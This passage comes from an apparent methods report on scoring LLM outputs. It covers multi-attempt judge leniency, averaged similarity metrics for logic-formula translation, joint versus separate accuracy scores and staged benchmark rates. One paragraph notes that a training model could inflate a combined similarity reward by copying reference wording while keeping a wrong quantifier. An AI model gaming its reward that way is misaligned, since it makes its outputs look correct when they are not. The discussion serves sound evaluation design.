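A judge that is adequate for single attempts can be much too lenient when a model gets several attempts and needs only one success. With four attempts, Sage's joint success rose from 50.3% to 73.3%, but the judge also had four chances to accept a bad translation. If a judge accepts 10% of bad translations and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of four bad translations is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

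### Averages of similarity scores

Thatikonda and colleagues combine pairs of similarity scores, which don't give a separate verdict on whether a formula is correct. An average of two of them is

S = wS₁ + (1 − w)S₂,

where w is between 0 and 1. It can never be lower than the smaller score or higher than the larger one.

An error that barely lowers either of two scores also barely lowers their weighted average. On the MALLS dataset, formulas with "for all" and "there is" swapped still average 0.94 on BLEU and 0.99 on BERTScore, so any weighted average of the two gives these wrong formulas a mean score of at least 0.94. An equal mixture of BLEU and the graph-based score Smatch++ is much better at detecting a missing or added "not", averaging about 0.36 for such errors. But it averages 0.95 for the wrong quantifier and only 0.66 when just the names have changed, even though a renamed formula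 is correct if a key explains the new names.

Thatikonda and colleagues find that combining scores improves agreement with an LLM judge's rankings. They measure disagreement with the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between two sets of ranks. On the FOLIO dataset, combining BERTScore with BLEU reduces the error from 0.85 for BERTScore alone to 0.83. On MALLS, the same combination reduces it from 0.79 to 0.78. These gains are small, and the judge ranked candidates only by closeness to the reference.

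Scores that combine form and correctness have been suggested as rewards for training translation models. A model could then raise its reward by copying the reference's vocabulary while still using the wrong quantifier. A low combined score also wouldn't show whether the model had harmlessly changed names or left out a "not". Where a solver can check whether the translation is logically equivalent to the reference, using that result instead avoids both problems.

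### One number or several

Galeone and colleagues argue for a single score, joint accuracy, because a user either receives a usable correct answer or doesn't. A single score also makes it harder to choose a flattering result after the experiment. With separate scores, the developers of Qwen2.5-32B could emphasise its format rate, and those of Qwen3-8B its conditional accuracy.

The case for separate scores is that they help an engineer see what to fix. A joint accuracy of 4% could come from a model that solves most problems but writes unreadable XML, or from one that writes perfect XML but solves almost nothing. Joint accuracy can also stay nearly the same when changes in form and correctness offset each other. o4-mini's joint accuracy was about 79% without the inference rules and 78% with them, but with the rules its malformed outputs doubled and its well-formed wrong derivations fell by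 more than half.

A test with several stages can report the success rate at each one. *SANE* (2026) does this for two methods of generating test cases for LLM judges. A candidate recipe for a test must suit the scoring rule, produce a usable case, and still apply to that case:

| Method | Suitable recipe | Usable case, given a suitable recipe | Still applies, given both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
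| SANE | 81.2% | 70.8% | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| JRH | 71.4% | 86.0% | 98.6% | 60.6% |

The last column is the product of the other three. The methods' overall rates are similar, but SANE loses more cases when turning a suitable recipe into a usable case, while JRH loses more at the start. A Lean benchmark could likewise multiply the share of outputs that parse, the share of parsed outputs that compile, and the share of compiled outputs that are faithful. Each later rate still has the selection effect described above, since it covers only the outputs that passed the earlier stages.

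*VARM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for moderating abusive speech in Chinese, combines the two approaches. Its main score requires a complete record in which the category, the target of the abuse and several other fields are right, and unreadable outputs count as zero. It also reports a *hidden-error rate*, which is the share of outputs with a wrong complete record among those with the right category. For proofs, the equivalent would be the share of right final answers that come with a faulty proof. If a model answers 90 of 100 problems correctly and 60 of those answers have valid proofs, its hidden-error rate is 30 / 90, or 33%. From the joint accuracy of 60% alone, a reader could not tell whether the other 40 answers were wrong or were right but had faulty proofs.

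The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an evaluator can rank models by joint accuracy and also report the format rate. Readers can then divide joint accuracy by the format rate to get conditional accuracy, if the format rate isn't zero. They can't calculate recovered accuracy this way, because it requires someone to grade the malformed outputs. It may matter more, though, when the question is about reasoning rather than usability.

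The most informative option is to publish a separate count for each combination of form and correctness. Of the 100 outputs at the beginning of this section, 30 are well formed and correct, 50 are well formed but wrong, 20 are malformed but correct, and none are malformed and wrong. An evaluator who can't grade malformed outputs should report those 20 as ungraded, so that readers don't mistake them for failures of logic.
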